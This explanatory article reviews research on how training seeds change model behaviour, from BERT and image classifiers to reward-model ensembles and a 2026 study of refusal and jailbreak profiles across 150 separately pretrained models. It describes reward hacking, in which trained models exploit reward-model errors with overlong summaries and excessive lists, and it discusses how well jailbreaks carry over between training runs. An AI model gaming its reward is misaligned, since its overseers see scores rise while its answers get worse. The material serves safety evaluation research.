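Experiments that repeat only fine-tuning miss whatever disagreement comes from pretraining. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT in five sizes with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned every base model five times. On MNLI, two models with the same base but different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 7.2% of sentence pairs at the smallest size and 8.6% at the largest. When the pretraining seed also differed, disagreement rose to 10.7% and 10.1%, respectively. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

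Changing the fine-tuning seed alone therefore produced between two thirds and 85% of the disagreement, and a new pretraining seed added 1.5 to 3.5 points. Those added points can understate the effect of the pretraining seed. Either seed can flip an uncertain answer, so the two effects overlap, and whichever seed changes second will seem to matter less. MNLI is also an ordinary test, and on the stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues, the pretraining seed had a clear effect that repeated fine-tuning of one base model would have missed.

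Zhong and colleagues tested whether larger models are worse on some inputs. One copy of BERT-Large was worse than one copy of the smaller BERT-Base on 4.5% of pairs and better on 7%. But two copies of BERT-Base disagree with each other on about 8%, so most of the apparent losses could be due to the seed. The team averaged over many seeds and subtracted the differences expected from chance. This showed that BERT-Large was worse than the smallest model on at least 4% of pairs, even though its overall accuracy was ten points higher.

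A developer who compares a new model's refusals with the old model's, prompt by prompt, has the same problem. Retraining the old model with a different seed would also have let through some of the prompts that the old model refused and the new one answers.

### How little the average can vary

The strongest evidence that results carry over comes from Jordan, whose 60,000 runs showed that a lucky seed on one half of a test set is hardly better than average on the other half. From the same runs, Jordan estimated how much the networks' true accuracy varies, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get picture *i* wrong, and let *n* be the number of test pictures. The estimated variance of true accuracy is

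σ² = *n*/(*n* − 1) × [ Var(test score) − (1/*n*²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ].

The sum is the variance that test scores would have if errors on different pictures were independent. Any variance beyond that reflects real differences in quality between runs.

For fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the test scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. The excess implies that true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and found almost the same value for true accuracy, 0.034 points, although the test scores had a standard deviation of 0.118 points.

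For these classifiers, the accuracy of one run predicts the accuracy of the next very well. Most runs differ in accuracy by a few hundredths of a percentage point at most, which is too small a difference for the test to detect.

All of this can hold even if the runs give different answers. The expected share of pictures that exactly one of two runs gets right is twice the average of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Using Jordan's figures, this is about 4.2%, or 420 of the 10,000 test pictures. The first run is right on roughly half of these and the second on the other half, so their totals hardly differ.

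Jordan also proves that the variance of true accuracy equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly chosen inputs. Accuracy therefore varies between runs only if errors tend to occur together, whereas disagreement depends on how uncertain each individual answer is. In CIFAR-10, errors almost never occur together, since a run that misclassifies a picture of a frog is hardly more likely to misclassify a picture of a truck. In the subject-object swaps of McCoy and colleagues, however, one shortcut can decide all the answers. If errors on the swaps had been independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs would have been at most 4 points even on a test of only 100 sentences, but it was 17.

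Jordan reports three situations in which true accuracy varies much more:

- **Short training.** After four passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points.
- **Unstable fine-tuning.** Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-Base but 2.08 for BERT-Large, whose test accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs.
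- **Distribution shift.** When Jordan tested the ImageNet networks on ObjectNet, on artistic renditions and on sketches, the standard deviation was between 0.18 and 0.26 points. On a new set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet, it was only 0.07.

Accuracy varies five to eight times as much under distribution shift as on the ordinary test, but the variation is still small in absolute terms. Among 50 runs, two will typically differ by a little over one point in accuracy on sketches, far less than the 66-point range on subject-object swaps. The sketches mix many objects and visual features, while the swaps isolate one rule that a model either applies or doesn't. A refusal test that pools many types of harmful request probably resembles the sketches, and a test of a single jailbreak technique may be closer to the swaps.

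### How tiny differences grow

Runs diverge because training amplifies very small differences. Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same seed but multiplied one randomly chosen weight in one of them by 1.001 at the start. After long training, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. After short training, changing the weight produced less disagreement (7.0% to 7.5%) than changing the seed (about 8.5%).

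The effects of different sources of randomness on test scores are not additive. When Jordan varied only the starting weights and kept the data order and the random alterations of the pictures fixed, test scores after 64 passes through the data varied as much as when all three changed.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when during training this sensitivity occurs. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and then trained both on identical data in an identical order, with all other randomness removed. Afterwards they measured the *loss barrier* between the two. For final weights θ and θ′, this is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

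*L*(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − α*L*(θ) − (1 − α)*L*(θ′).

Here α sets how much of each network's weights goes into the blend. If every blend has a low loss, the networks lie in the same low-loss region, or *basin*. A barrier is a stretch of higher loss on the path between them.

Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different basins, but the same change later in training was not. Gradually raising the learning rate at the start and using wider or shallower networks made training more stable, but didn't remove the early sensitivity. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. This helps explain why fine-tuned models agree so often, but doesn't guarantee that they will, because stability varied greatly between tasks and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

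Tiny rounding errors in the hardware can supply the initial difference between runs. Jordan found that changing the numerical precision of only the first training step had a similar effect to changing one weight by one part in a thousand. Rounding may be why Chang and colleagues' reruns of a language model diverged despite using the same seed.

Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order and still have a barrier on the straight path between them, so a barrier alone doesn't show that they behave differently. For the 100 BERT models, however, basins do match behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models relying on word overlap lay in one basin and those making more use of syntax lay in another.

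Brown and colleagues investigated where in the networks the difference arises. They took the ten best and ten worst models on the relevant HANS sentences and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of another. The joined networks still worked well on MNLI when both parts came from the same group, but when the parts came from different groups, accuracy fell sharply once more than three quarters of the layers came from the model supplying the early layers. The groups therefore share most of their processing and differ in the last layers. Brown and colleagues needed only ordinary MNLI sentences to see this, which suggests that comparing two runs internally could reveal a difference that doesn't show in their test scores. However, they needed the HANS results to form the groups.

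### Runs that fall into two groups

If runs end in basins with different strategies, their scores may form separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such clusters on several tasks. In one, they trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer numbers well and others failed, with few in between.

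The researchers also studied Qwen2.5, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. Pretraining it many times would have cost too much, so they replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values and continued training with 80 seeds. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around that level or higher. A version of Qwen2.5 three times as large had no group near zero even at 10%. The split didn't appear in the training loss, whose values formed a single smooth peak.

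In a third experiment, the models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and a rule based on word order. Zhao and colleagues then tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer models followed the structural rule every time, but some never did. The scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because these models were too small to apply either rule consistently.

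When runs form clusters, the average score may describe none of them, and testing one successful run does not reveal that others fail. Scoring answers by probability instead of as right or wrong did not remove the clusters, so strict scoring alone does not explain them.

In the MMLU experiment, the failing group disappeared when the researchers added more relevant examples or used a larger model. Developers train large models on many refusals, probably far more than are needed for runs to respond alike to plain harmful requests. Runs could still differ on behaviour that appears only rarely in the training data. More data doesn't always help, however. In the question experiment, some runs still learned the word-order rule even when every sentence meant to distinguish the two rules supported the structural one.

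### Fifty pretraining runs

Most of these experiments repeat fine-tuning, use small synthetic tasks or train image classifiers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) instead repeated the pretraining of text-generating language models in *PolyPythias*. They added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All runs used the same English text, but the seed determined the starting weights and how the program shuffled and grouped the text.

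During pretraining, models of the same size reached similar accuracy on standard benchmarks and improved at similar points. The team classed only two of the 50 runs as outliers, meaning that their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in their training loss.

A developer would probably notice such a run, because a loss spike is visible during training. The two runs' weight statistics also diverged from those of the other runs well before their benchmark scores fell, although the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably. The differences that D'Amour and colleagues found are harder to catch because ordinary training and test scores do not reveal them.

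Models trained from different seeds again had similar accuracy but often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between seeds was about 0.5, which means two models chose the same option about 62% of the time if the questions had four options and the answers were evenly spread. These models were small and often wrong, so they had much more room to disagree than highly accurate models would.

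Scores on gender bias tests varied widely between seeds. The team attributed this to unreliable benchmarks, which had too few items or poorly written ones, rather than to real differences in bias. The same doubt applies to some of D'Amour and colleagues' stereotype results, particularly a comparison of just five base models on a public stereotype benchmark. Their pronoun result is stronger because models that shared a base model had similar scores, which noise in the test items alone would not explain.

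## Reward models that score alike in testing and differ in use

A training seed could affect safety behaviour through the reward model, a second network that developers use to teach a language model which answers to give and when to refuse. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the language model tries, and people can't judge that many. So developers collect a smaller set of human comparisons, usually between two answers to the same prompt, and train the reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They usually build the reward model from a language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

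The standard method turns the difference between two scores into a prediction. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, then

P(*y*₂ preferred to *y*₁) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁)),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps a difference of zero to 50% and large differences to nearly 0% or 100%.

Errors in the scores matter because reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates long or falsely confident answers, the language model learns to produce more of them. This is called *reward hacking*. A developer who watches only the reward will see it rise while the answers get worse. Reinforcement learning also creates its own distribution shift, because it leads the language model to produce answers unlike those that people compared to train the reward model.

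### How a small difference in scores can grow

Developers usually limit the search by penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence between the trained model π and the starting model π₀. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, build on the known solution to this problem:

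π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/λ) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because λ divides the reward, a weaker penalty magnifies every score, errors included. They prove that the loss from training on an imperfect reward model grows with the size of its errors and with 1/λ.

The same formula shows how two reward models could produce different language models. Suppose the starting model refuses a prompt half the time and complies half the time, and λ is 0.05. One reward model scores the refusal 0.1 higher than the compliant answer, and another scores it 0.1 lower. Both scores are close to a tie, since a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52.5% for the higher-scoring answer. Yet under the ideal solution, the language model refuses 88% of the time with the first reward model and 12% with the second.

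Actual training may separate the two models less. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short of the theoretical optimum. *Best-of-n*, which samples *n* answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score, came close to it without further training.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, hoped that disagreement among reward models would flag unreliable scores. They fine-tuned groups of reward models from one pretrained model, giving each a new random final layer and a different sample of the data. Disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.36 with the error, so it explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the shared pretraining had made the reward models too similar.

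A year later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) repeated the pretraining as well in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained Google's T5 language model with five seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each base model five times per task. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging an assistant's answers, and checking whether news summaries were faithful to the article.

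The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. Accuracy on the news task averaged 86.7%, 88.3% and 91.3% from the smallest model size to the largest, with standard deviations of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.5 percentage points. The table gives accuracy for the other two tasks, with standard deviations in brackets. It also shows how often two reward models picked the same answer from 16 candidates when they shared a pretraining seed and when they didn't.

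| Task and number of parameters | Accuracy (%) | Same pick, shared pretraining seed (%) | Same pick, different pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 65.8 (0.3) | 69.5 | 44.7 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 69.3 (0.7) | 65.1 | 39.4 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 71.4 (0.8) | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Assistant answers, 220 million | 66.7 (0.7) | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| Assistant answers, 770 million | 68.5 (0.4) | 57.9 | 41.3 |
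| Assistant answers, 3 billion | 69.2 (0.6) | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, though they agreed far more often than the roughly 6% expected from picking at random. The fine-tuning seed alone accounted for much of this disagreement, and for a larger share of it in larger models. At the smallest size, reward models with a shared base disagreed 55% as often as those with different bases on Reddit summaries and 64% as often on assistant answers. At the largest size, the figures were 72% and 80%, similar to what Zhong and colleagues found for BERT.

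Different picks may do little harm if the top candidates are about equally good, so Eisenstein and colleagues also had the reward models score each other's picks. With 64 Reddit summaries to choose from, the largest reward models gave their own picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a summary chosen at random. Reward models with the same base but a different fine-tuning seed scored those picks at 2.63, so about 89% of the apparent improvement carried over. Those with a different pretraining seed scored them at 2.35, so about 76% carried over. Some of the improvement that carried over could be an error the reward models share.

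### How disagreement reaches the trained model

When Eisenstein and colleagues used one of these reward models for reinforcement learning, the language model adapted to that reward model. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per post and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially when λ was small, and they were least similar between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

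The researchers checked whether this made the answers worse by scoring them with a larger reward model that they had not used in training. They also tried averaging the scores of five reward models, which should help if the models make different errors. The next table shows the larger model's average score for assistant answers after training with the smallest reward models.

| Reward used in training | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
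|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward hardly mattered. Weakening the penalty made the answers much worse when training used a single reward model or five built on the same pretrained model, but only somewhat worse when it used five separately pretrained ones. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With 3 billion parameters and λ = 0.025, even a single reward model led to a score of 2.32, and averaging the rewards from five models with different pretraining seeds led to 2.55.

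The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons. The ensembles did better in this evaluation too, but it revealed more reward hacking than the first one had.

### Errors that appear with every seed

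Averaging reward models with different pretraining seeds did not stop five kinds of reward hacking that Eisenstein and colleagues identified by hand. Assistants formatted too many answers as lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, while news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual mistakes less likely. The researchers suggest that these answers were so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

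The overlong summaries came from the training recipe, so testing one run would have revealed them. The same was true of the failures on passive sentences that all 100 copies of BERT shared. The lists may have depended more on the seed. They made up about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons, but roughly 50% with three of the five reward models and with their ensemble.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limits of averaging mathematically. If *J* reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

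σ² (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

Averaging five reward models with a correlation of 0.5 leaves 60% of the variance of a single model. Adding more models cannot reduce it below 50%.

They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share. If they all overrate long answers by one point, their scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or an automatic check of the answer.

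Monteiro Paes and colleagues are more optimistic about ensembles. They prove that, under certain assumptions, averaging *n* reward models brings the trained model's reward towards the ideal at a rate of 1/√*n*. This requires the reward models' errors to cancel out as *n* grows, and shared errors don't cancel. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes such a failure in a language model trained on mathematics problems with several models as judges. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

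### Ten reward models on a shared base

In a newer experiment, reported in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same set of roughly 50,000 comparisons. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark that includes safety prompts and gives each prompt a better and a worse answer. They measured how much the ten scores for the better answer varied, on a scale from 1 to 20, and did the same for the difference between the two answers' scores. Variation in the difference matters more because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change its preferences.

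| RewardBench subset | Median variance, better answer's score | Median variance, difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The reward models' scores for the better answer varied most on the safety prompts, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Much of this variation came from some models scoring both answers higher than other models did, since the difference between the two answers' scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points. That is still far more than the roughly 0.1 points on reasoning prompts. These figures don't measure how often the models preferred opposite answers, which also depends on how far apart the two answers' scores were.

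The ten reward models were much more alike than models from ten full training runs would be. Banerjee and colleagues first fine-tuned one reward model based on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They froze everything except its final layer, added nine more final layers beside it, and trained all ten together. Each reward model therefore had only 2,048 weights of its own, and all ten received the same internal representation of each answer.

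The experiment probably understates how much full runs would differ, given how much separate pretraining mattered in Eisenstein and colleagues' results. *UMM-RM* (2025) also cites research in which reward models with separate trainable weights inside the network defended better against reward hacking than ones that differed only in the final layer. However, the experiment could also overstate the difference, because the ten final layers trained for only half a pass through the data and some of their disagreement may be left over from their random starting values.

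A frozen base also hides the lasting influence of pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. Two of them, one on each base, were trained by the same developer on the same comparisons. When they scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also tend to rank their own base model's answers higher than other reward models do, whatever comparisons they learned from. Both results show that differences from pretraining can remain after training on human preferences, but neither indicates how large a seed's effect would be, because Gemma and Llama differ in far more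 than their seeds.

Reward models that differ only in their final layer can still lead to different outcomes. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues put 20 final layers on a shared Llama base and used each resulting reward model to train separate language models, keeping the reinforcement learning seed fixed. They then used an independent reward model to check whether each language model had improved on its starting point. Of the models trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 28% failed to improve when they stayed very close to the starting model, and 64% failed when they were allowed to move furthest from it. For the smaller Pythia, the figures were 16% and 38%.

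Those percentages are rough, especially for Qwen2.5. The penalty also constrained some runs more tightly than others, so the final layer wasn't the only cause. The reward models predicted human preferences correctly only 58.6% of the time on average, so a developer with a better reward model should see fewer failures.

Banerjee and colleagues reduced the failure rate for Qwen2.5 to between 5% and 7% by giving less weight to scores on which the final layers disagreed. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used a similar method with the earlier ten-member ensemble, and 5% of GPT-2 models ended up worse than their starting point, down from 29%, with 80 training runs per method. Neither method can correct an error that all the final layers share, because such an error causes no disagreement.

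## Refusal across separate pretraining runs

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues published what appears to be the first experiment that repeats pretraining and then teaches every resulting model to refuse. Two models built on the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same jailbreaks, while two from separate runs of one recipe had noticeably different weak points. Changing the pretraining text as well increased the difference only slightly. But the jailbreaks that worked best against one run usually worked against another.

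### The 150 models

Pretraining many models is expensive, so Chang and colleagues started from existing ones. These came from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which pretrained models on 25 collections of text to test whether small experiments can show which text will produce the best large model. The collections differ in their sources, how strictly poor documents were filtered out, and how duplicates were removed. For each collection, the team trained three models with a billion parameters, each from a different seed, on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On most ordinary benchmark tasks, the accuracy of the three runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some collections.

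Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training, copied from an open model called OLMo 2. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, of which about 111,000 concerned safety. The second stage trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. They post-trained each base model separately with two seeds, which gave 150 models. Only the pretraining text and the seeds varied, so each text collection stands for one training recipe.

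The 150 models form three kinds of pairs. In 75 pairs, the two models share a base model and differ only in the post-training seed. In 300 pairs, they come from separate pretraining runs of the same recipe. In the remaining 10,800 pairs, they come from different recipes.

Besides the 3,212 jailbreaks, the researchers used 1,240 undisguised harmful requests and 1,774 harmless requests. They dropped test prompts that overlapped heavily with the post-training data, because a model might refuse those from memory. A model's *refusal profile* is the list of its refusal rates on each prompt, measured over 20 answers per prompt. Counting non-refusals instead of refusals would give the same correlations between models.

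A correlation of 1 means that two models' refusal rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, not that the rates are equal. If one model failed exactly 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation therefore measures whether two models fail on the same prompts, and their average failure rates need a separate comparison.

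### Correcting for the small number of answers

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a model's refusal rate on a prompt. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, one batch of 20 answers might contain 8 refusals and the next 12. The estimated refusal rates of two identical models would therefore have a correlation below 1, and without a correction for this sampling error, every pair of models would look less similar than it is.

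Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. They first measured how well each model agrees with itself. They split its 20 answers to each prompt into two sets of 10, computed a profile from each set, and correlated the two. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the profile based on all 20 answers is

ρ = 2*h*/(1 + *h*).

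For example, halves that correlate at 0.90 give a reliability of about 0.95. The corrected correlation between two models is then

*r* / √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where *r* is the correlation they actually measured and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two reliabilities. In a set of twelve models from one recipe, reliabilities were around 0.94. The correction raised the average correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for models with the same base model, and from 0.767 to 0.811 for models from separate runs.

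A further check suggests that the correction works. The researchers repeated the post-training of those twelve models with the same base models and post-training seeds, changing only how they spread the computation over the processors. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions averaged 0.9999, so the two versions agreed with each other as well as each agreed with itself.

### Which jailbreaks work

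Across all 25 recipes, the corrected correlation averaged 0.984 for models with the same base model, 0.811 for separate runs of one recipe, and 0.779 for different recipes. The order was the same in every recipe. The lowest correlation between models with the same base model was 0.966, and the highest between separate runs of one recipe was 0.857, so the two groups did not overlap.

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues predicted in writing that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run. The recipes differed only in their pretraining text, so the result doesn't mean that recipes in general matter little.

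Refusal rates in the main recipe varied widely from prompt to prompt. Given that variation, a correlation of 0.98 means that two models' rates on the same prompt typically differ by about 6 percentage points, after adjusting for any difference in their average refusal rates. A correlation of 0.81 means a typical difference of about 21 points.

Part of any correlation comes from the prompts. Some jailbreaks work against almost all of these models, and some requests are so plainly harmful that almost all the models refuse them. The researchers could remove this shared part for 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 91 ways of wrapping a request with 300 harmful requests. For each model, they estimated the strength of every wrapper and the difficulty of every request, then subtracted both. The remainders, which reflect how each model responded to particular combinations, had a correlation of 0.946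 for models with the same base model, but only 0.421 for separate runs and 0.365 for different recipes.

A model's profile can identify the pretraining run it came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference, then matched each model from the other post-training seed to the reference with the most similar profile. This found the right run all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. When a run was missing from the references, they identified its recipe in 24 of 50 attempts (48%), compared with about 4% for random guessing. The recipe therefore also affects the profile, but much less than the individual run does.

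The ranking of attacks also depended on the run. The wrapper that worked best against one model also worked best against the other in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs of the recipe. Some of these changes could be explained by wrappers that were nearly equal in success, but larger leads also reversed. When one wrapper was 10 to 20 points more successful than another against one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of cases against a model from another run and in 2.2% against a model with the same base model. The most dangerous attack a red team finds on one checkpoint may therefore not be the most dangerous on a model from another run.

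### How much carries over

The same data also support a more reassuring reading. The correlation is high, at 0.811, so one run's profile accounts for about two thirds of the variation in another's (0.811² ≈ 0.66). Tests of blunt requests also carry over better than tests of jailbreaks. The table shows the main comparisons.

| Comparison between two models | Same base model | Separate runs, same recipe | Different recipes |
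|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on jailbreaks | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Correlation on undisguised harmful requests | 0.990 | 0.890 | 0.861 |
| Correlation on harmless requests | 0.987 | 0.867 | 0.844 |
| Jailbreaks that work reliably on one and also on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Success of one model's most effective jailbreaks on the other, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

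The last row covers the 322 jailbreaks, a tenth of the total, that most often got past the first model. A prompt could enter this group through a lucky batch of answers and then seem less effective on any later test. To avoid this, the researchers chose the group using half of the first model's answers and measured its success on the other half. The prompts worked only about 7% less often against a second model, trained separately with the same recipe. If they got past the first model 90% of the time, they would get past the second about 84% of the time. If the first model's failures had not helped predict the second's, that rate would have been about 53%, the average for all the jailbreaks by the judge's labels.

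The figure of 60.9% looks worse partly because it depends on a strict threshold. Chang and colleagues called a jailbreak reliable against a model if at least 90% of the answers were not refusals. A prompt that gets through 91% of the time on one run and 88% on the next counts as reliable only on the first. Even models with the same base model shared only 75.0% of their reliable jailbreaks, although their profiles were almost identical. About 22% of all jailbreaks were reliable against a given model, so 60.9% is nearly three times the share expected if runs failed independently.

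Complete reversals between runs were rare. One run failed at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time on only 0.2% of jailbreaks, about 7 of the 3,211 in this comparison. Of the jailbreaks that reliably got past a second run, the first run had refused only about one in 200 at least 90% of the time. A tester who collected 20 answers per prompt from the first run would have seen at least occasional failures on nearly all the others.

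That result helps a developer find where a new run may be weak. It is less helpful for finding where the run is strong, because a prompt that occasionally gets through the first run may get through the next almost every time. The set of reliable jailbreaks also shrinks quickly as more models are included, with only 6.8% reliable against all six models of a recipe and 0.4% against all 150. Only 0.4% of jailbreaks failed at least 90% of the time against every model.

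The high correlation also helps attackers, who can develop jailbreaks on one run and expect most of their success to carry over to another. Retraining a model with a new seed would therefore be a poor defence against known jailbreaks.

The released OLMo 2 model of the same size had the same kind of post-training but different pretraining. Its profile had an average correlation of 0.636 with those of the experiment's 150 models. Separate runs of one recipe were far from identical, but they resembled each other much more than they resembled the released model.

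### How often a model fails

The recipe had more influence on how often a model failed than on which jailbreaks it failed on. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's average failure rate on the jailbreaks and corrected it for the judge's false alarms. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the corrected rate between the 150 models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

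These shares are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run. They also depend on the judge. With Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%. With either judge, the two seeds together explain a large part of the variation, about half with WildGuard and about three quarters with Qwen3Guard. On harmless requests, where a refusal is a mistake, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance and the recipe for only 12%.

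The absolute differences were moderate. After the correction, average failure rates ranged from 21% to 36% across the 150 models and from 25% to 35% across the 25 recipes.

Even so, the failure rates varied more than they would if runs deviated independently on each prompt, as Jordan's image classifiers nearly did on each photograph. Under independence, two runs could differ by 21 points on a typical prompt and still have nearly the same average over 3,212 prompts, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. By WildGuard's labels, a single model was about 3.4 points from its recipe's average, more than ten times as far. A run that is weak against one jailbreak therefore tends to be weak against others, although some of the shared variation may come from the judge. This matters for a pass mark because adding more prompts of the same kind won't remove these differences.

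Comparisons of released models also suggest that overall refusal rates depend heavily on how developers train a model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, reports that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them. For example, on ToxiGen, a test built around statements about demographic groups, the over-refusal rate rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% between Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. The audit concludes that one snapshot appears reasonably representative of models with the same post-training lineage. This conclusion concerns overall rates, not individual prompts. The audit also compares successive releases, which differ in much more than their seeds.

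### Pretraining again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether a developer could reproduce a pretraining run by recording its seed. They pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, code and data order, then gave each new base model the usual post-training with four seeds.

Models from these reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other and with those from the original run. The correlation was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a base model. Repeating the seed therefore produced only about 18% of the increase in correlation that comes from sharing a base model. On harmless requests, the average correlation was lower for the same seed (0.819) than for different seeds (0.851).

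In a shorter experiment, the researchers started three runs from identical weights and compared them after every step. The weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. A full rerun's final weights were 94% as far from the original run's as the final weights of a run with a different seed were.

Different hardware was not the main reason the runs differed. The two reruns shared a hardware and software setup, while the original run used other machines and somewhat different software. The reruns' correlation with each other was 0.851, compared with 0.839 and 0.842 with the original, and the researchers couldn't tell this difference from chance.

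Two additional runs tested whether the starting weights or the data order matters more. One used the starting weights of one released model and the data order of another, and the second did the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 between models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. Sharing just one of the two did not make models detectably more similar.

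These results come from one recipe and one repeated seed, so the exact size of the seed's effect is uncertain. They do show that a seed number is not enough to reproduce a pretrained model's weak points on ordinary hardware. A saved copy of the base model is far more useful, because repeating post-training from that copy with the original post-training seed produced models with indistinguishable refusal profiles.

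The early sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found may explain much of this, since a rerun of pretraining repeats the sensitive period, while a rerun of post-training starts after it.

### Why BERT gave a different answer

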